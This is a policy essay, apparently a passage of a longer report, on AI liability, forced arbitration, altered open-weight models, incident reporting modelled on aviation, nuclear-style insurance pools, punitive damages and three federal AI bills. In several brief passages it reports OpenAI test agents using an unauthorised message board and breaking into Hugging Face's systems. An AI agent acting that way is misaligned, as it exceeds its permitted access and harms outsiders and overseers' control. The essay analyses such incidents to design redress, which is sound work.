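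Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper for the user than a trial, and lawyers have sometimes put pressure on companies by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once. But the hearings are private, so when a user wins there is no public finding, and the next user has to start again.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would ban forced arbitration and liability waivers and allow class actions. A state probably can't do all of this by itself, because the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrides most state laws that single out arbitration agreements. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied the act to strike down a California rule protecting class actions. Congress could change this for AI injuries, as it did in 2022 for claims of sexual assault and harassment.

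The bill would also void contracts that make someone else cover the developer's losses. Without such a rule, a developer with more bargaining power than its customers could pay the injured patient and then make the pharmacy reimburse it, even for an error that only the developer could have prevented.

### Models that someone else has altered

Suppose the developer publishes its model's weights instead of running the model on its own computers. An anonymous programmer removes the safeguards on medical advice and posts the result, and a small pharmacy downloads it. After a patient takes the wrong dose, the developer blames the programmer, whom nobody can find, and the pharmacy has no money.

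A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier developers as manufacturers of their models, except where a third party has substantially altered the model. The exception is fair to a developer whose customer trained the error into the model, but it deprives the patient of the one defendant who could pay. The bill provides for joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full sum from any liable party, but this doesn't help if the alteration exempts the developer.

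A better test is whether the developer should have expected the alteration. Some American courts already apply this test to ordinary machines, for example when a factory removes a safety guard that slows down work. If a developer's tests showed that anyone could remove its model's safeguards in an afternoon, the developer took that risk by publishing the model.

This rule would discourage developers from publishing model weights. A developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so the only sure way to avoid liability would be not to publish. That would hurt researchers who study models and small businesses that can't afford a commercial service. A legislature could limit the damage by applying the rule only to dangers serious enough that the developer should have tested for them before publication.

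### Too small to regulate, or unable to pay

A company could train a model solely to answer dosing questions, using less computing power than SB 53's threshold. If the model's answers hurt many patients, that law would not require the company to report anything to California.

The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal draft of June 2026 also required a company to have more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer, a condition the state laws don't have. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that this would exempt a well-funded lab that sells nothing, and named Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as the obvious example.

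Size thresholds make sense for expensive duties such as twice-yearly audits, but they are hard to justify for a duty to tell a victim what happened. Ordinary negligence and product liability law has no size threshold, so a small developer's victims can still sue if they learn enough to do so.

At the other extreme, the damage may be far larger than any company's assets. Suppose a careless release has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which makes the expected harm $1 billion. A developer with $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A precaution that costs $100 million and removes the risk would therefore be well worth it for society but not for the company, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

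This is a serious weakness in proposals for strict liability alone. The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes a strict liability bill to give victims of catastrophic harm a remedy without proving negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The bill would make such a case much easier to win, but if the harm is large enough, the defendant won't have the money to pay the full award.

### What pilots can admit

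Bigger sanctions encourage developers to take more care but also to disclose less. Companies' lawyers have surely noticed that states are using OpenAI's own admissions against it. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for fifty years.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA (2021), the crew told their company, but there was no system for sharing the warning with other airlines. The pilots' association AOPA says the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, said it hadn't known what to do with United's report.

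The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a dangerous mistake can send a report to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA's staff look for hazards in the reports and remove the names from them. The FAA can't use a report against the person who sent it unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

The FAA may still learn of the mistake from another source and find that the pilot broke a rule. The pilot remains responsible for the violation, but the FAA normally waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the mistake within ten days, didn't make it deliberately and hasn't broken the rules in the past five years. This policy appears in NASA's briefing on the system as "Waiver of Imposition of Sanction".

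People in aviation trust the system. It received about 3,000 reports a year at first, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and 94,302 in 2017, according to AOPA. Linda Connell, who ran it for NASA, told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in 36 years and a million reports. She also credited it with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical stages of flight such as take-off and landing.

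It is harder to show how many lives this has saved. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but much of that is due to better aircraft, training and radar. Reports are voluntary, so a rise in one kind may only mean that more people chose to report, and the reference entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating them as valid statistics. Funding is also short. Connell told the newsroom InvestigateWest that experts read every report within three days but fully processed only about 20 per cent, and that funding had been flat since 1997. There is good evidence that people report when they are protected, and the sterile cockpit rule is an example of a useful change that came from their reports.

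A reporting system for AI incidents could help someone like the OpenAI employee who saw agents using an unauthorised message board in May. The employee could have written to an agency that had no power to fine OpenAI, and the agency could have warned every developer running similar tests.

#### The victim's objection

A confidential report may make future accidents less likely without helping the current victim. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack confidentially and officials had removed the names, Hugging Face might never have learned who broke in.

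Aviation largely avoids this by keeping the protection for pilots who admit mistakes narrow. It doesn't cover accidents or stop an injured passenger from suing the airline. On most international flights, a treaty requires the airline to pay for proven injuries up to about $200,000 per passenger, even if it did nothing wrong.

Developers could have similar arrangements. A near miss inside the company could stay confidential, with protection for the employee who reports it. An incident that harmed an outsider could not be kept confidential, at least from that outsider, and the company would have no immunity from claims for damages.

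Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in 2025. VentureBeat (2025) described it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a duty to disclose how they train and specify their models. Unlike measures that protect employees or shield companies from regulators, the bill would shield developers from claims by people their systems injure. In effect, an injured patient would lose a legal claim against the developer in exchange for the disclosure.

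### A board that can insist on answers

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes. It can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or award damages. Since 1996 it has had to brief victims' families before it briefs the public. This is answerability separate from punishment or compensation, and families get it without having to sue.

A similar board for AI could have made OpenAI explain why its staff let the test continue on 27 June. The researchers OpenAI invited had no power to demand an explanation. The board couldn't investigate every wrong dose, but it could investigate a pattern of them and let patients' groups submit questions.

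The safety board has its own compromise between sanction and candour. Nobody can use its conclusions about the cause of a crash in a lawsuit for damages, though families can use the facts its investigators gathered. This encourages airlines and manufacturers to cooperate, but families have to prove the cause again in court. The compromise seems worth copying for AI, because victims of AI systems lack facts more than anything else.

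Congress would have to create the board. The Biden administration set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major hacks, but that board couldn't compel anyone to testify. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating a Chinese attack on telephone companies.

A duty to notify victims would be a cheaper reform and should come first. A developer often won't have the victims' names, so in the pharmacy case it would have to tell the pharmacy, which would have to contact every patient who received the faulty answer, much as pharmacies do when a manufacturer recalls a drug. The rule could allow a short delay when a notice would reveal a weakness attackers could still exploit. It should apply to developers of any size.

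### Making sure there is money to pay

The United States has required nuclear operators to arrange in advance for an accident that would bankrupt them since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. It works in layers:

1. Each large nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance.
2. If that runs out, the operator of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, this adds nearly $16 billion.
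3. If the damage is larger still, Congress has promised to decide what to do.

After a serious enough accident, operators also give up defences such as having been careful, so their liability is close to strict. The insurance covers anyone who might be liable, so victims don't have to work out whether the operator or a supplier caused the accident. When the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979, insurers began paying evacuated families' living expenses within days. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

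The scheme guarantees victims money, but only up to a ceiling. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at over 20 trillion yen (well above $100 billion). An accident that size in the United States would far exceed the ceiling, so victims would depend on Congress for most of their compensation. Critics reasonably call the ceiling a subsidy.

The shared layer is the most interesting part for AI because each company pays when another has an accident. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and AI developers might take a similar interest in one another's testing. But there are far fewer AI developers than nuclear operators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and each of five companies would have to contribute more than $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's shared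 layer. The largest technology companies could manage this, but a newer developer might have trouble, especially if the accident had also frightened its investors.

Insurers would also have to agree to take part. They know how often cars crash but have little experience of losses from AI agents. In late 2025, several asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A government might have to provide some of the cover at first, as the American government did for nuclear power.

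A no-fault fund would suit smaller injuries better. The pharmacy assistant receives a million dosing questions a year, so a levy of 50 cents on each would raise $500,000, enough to cover five injuries at $100,000 each before administrative costs. A patient would need to show only that the assistant gave a wrong answer and that an injury followed from it.

If every developer paid the same levy into a no-fault fund, careful companies would subsidise careless ones. The fund could instead charge each developer according to its record, as insurance for workplace injuries often does. Insurance and no-fault funds only compensate people for harm, so a fund should also be required to pass what it learns to an investigation board.

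### Punitive damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed another way around the judgment-proof problem. Nobody can collect a trillion dollars from a developer after a catastrophe, but the carelessness that could cause one will often cause smaller incidents first. Weil would let courts add punitive damages in the smaller cases, to charge the developer for the larger risk while it can still pay.

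The extra damages for each smaller incident that ends in a lawsuit would be *p* × (*H* − *A*) ÷ *q*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *H* is the harm it would do, *A* is the amount the developer could pay, and *q* is the chance of such a smaller incident. In the earlier example, *p* was one in a thousand, *H* was $1 trillion and *A* was $50 billion. If *q* is one in ten, the extra damages come to $9.5 billion.

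Current law wouldn't allow anything like this. California permits punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and a company owes them only if the misconduct was senior management's. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so if an attack cost the victim $5 million in repairs, punitive damages would normally stay below $50 million.

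Legislators could relax the first rule but not the second, which comes from the Constitution. Even if the law allowed it, no one knows how to estimate *p*. Two honest experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand, and the damages would change by the same factor.

The proposal correctly treats a near miss as evidence about how a company handles danger, which current law mostly ignores. But it would discourage disclosure more than any other reform here. A developer that could lose $9.5 billion over an incident nobody else has noticed has a strong reason not to report it. And a near miss that harmed nobody would normally give no one grounds to sue, so the proposal wouldn't cover the kind of incident that a confidential system is good at collecting reports about. Giving a regulator the power to stop unsafe tests seems a better response.

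### The case against wider liability

Supporters of broad developer liability often give industry's objections too little attention. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, and its developer never hears about most of them. The pharmacy, by contrast, knows its patients and decides whether a pharmacist checks the replies. If the developer has to pay for the pharmacy's carelessness, the pharmacy has less reason to be careful, and the developer's other customers pay more.

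Liability can also drive useful products off the market. In the mid-1980s, lawsuits led most makers of the whooping-cough vaccine to stop selling it in the United States, although the vaccine saved far more children than it could have hurt. Many of the lawsuits claimed, on weak evidence, that it had caused brain damage. A developer might likewise withdraw a useful AI medical assistant, and legal costs might put some smaller developers out of business.

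The history of vaccines is good evidence that badly designed liability can do harm, and it also shows how to fix the problem without abandoning victims. In 1986 Congress restricted lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers and set up a no-fault compensation programme. The programme is now financed by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, and it has paid out more than $5 billion. A legislature that wants to protect AI developers from lawsuits could pair that protection with a similarly funded compensation programme.

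These arguments are much weaker for harm by a developer's own agents. Hugging Face wasn't a customer, so OpenAI had no contract requiring it to take precautions. No useful product would leave the market if OpenAI had to pay for break-ins during its tests, though the tests would cost more. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, even OpenAI accepts liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, in its blueprint for federal legislation. The institute objects that the blueprint states this only as a principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard.

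### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would fill some of the gaps. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December 2026, when none had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that this version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and her former co-sponsor Jay Obernolte, a Republican, hasn't joined the new version. The revised bill relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it mainly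 makes developers more answerable to officials and auditors.

Trahan has put redress in a separate draft, the CLAIM Act. That draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A bystander would gain more from it than from the FRONTIER Act.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer would have to defend its decision while the regulator could still refuse, which no existing transparency law requires. But approval could make it harder for people the model later injures to sue. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2008, patients hurt by a medical device with full federal approval usually can't sue its maker under state law. The Court based that ruling on a clause in the medical device statute.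 Congress could prevent a similar outcome for AI by stating in the bill that approval is no defence to a claim for damages.

**The SAFE AI Act** is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, which would cover unreleased models such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

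Its liability rule would do the most for people outside the company, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face's case fits that description almost exactly. The rule may not cover the pharmacy's patient, since a wrong answer to someone who asked a question is hard to describe as an action against a third party. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills would give the patient a right to demand reasons from the developer.

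The bills will be hard to pass. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Anthropic has also been circulating its own draft bill, which *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes as much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

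Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, though its emergency powers would apply almost immediately. If Congress enacted it in July 2027 and the liability rule were among the delayed measures, a business attacked by an AI agent in 2028 would still have to find the money to sue under existing law or, as Hugging Face did, ask the developer for help.
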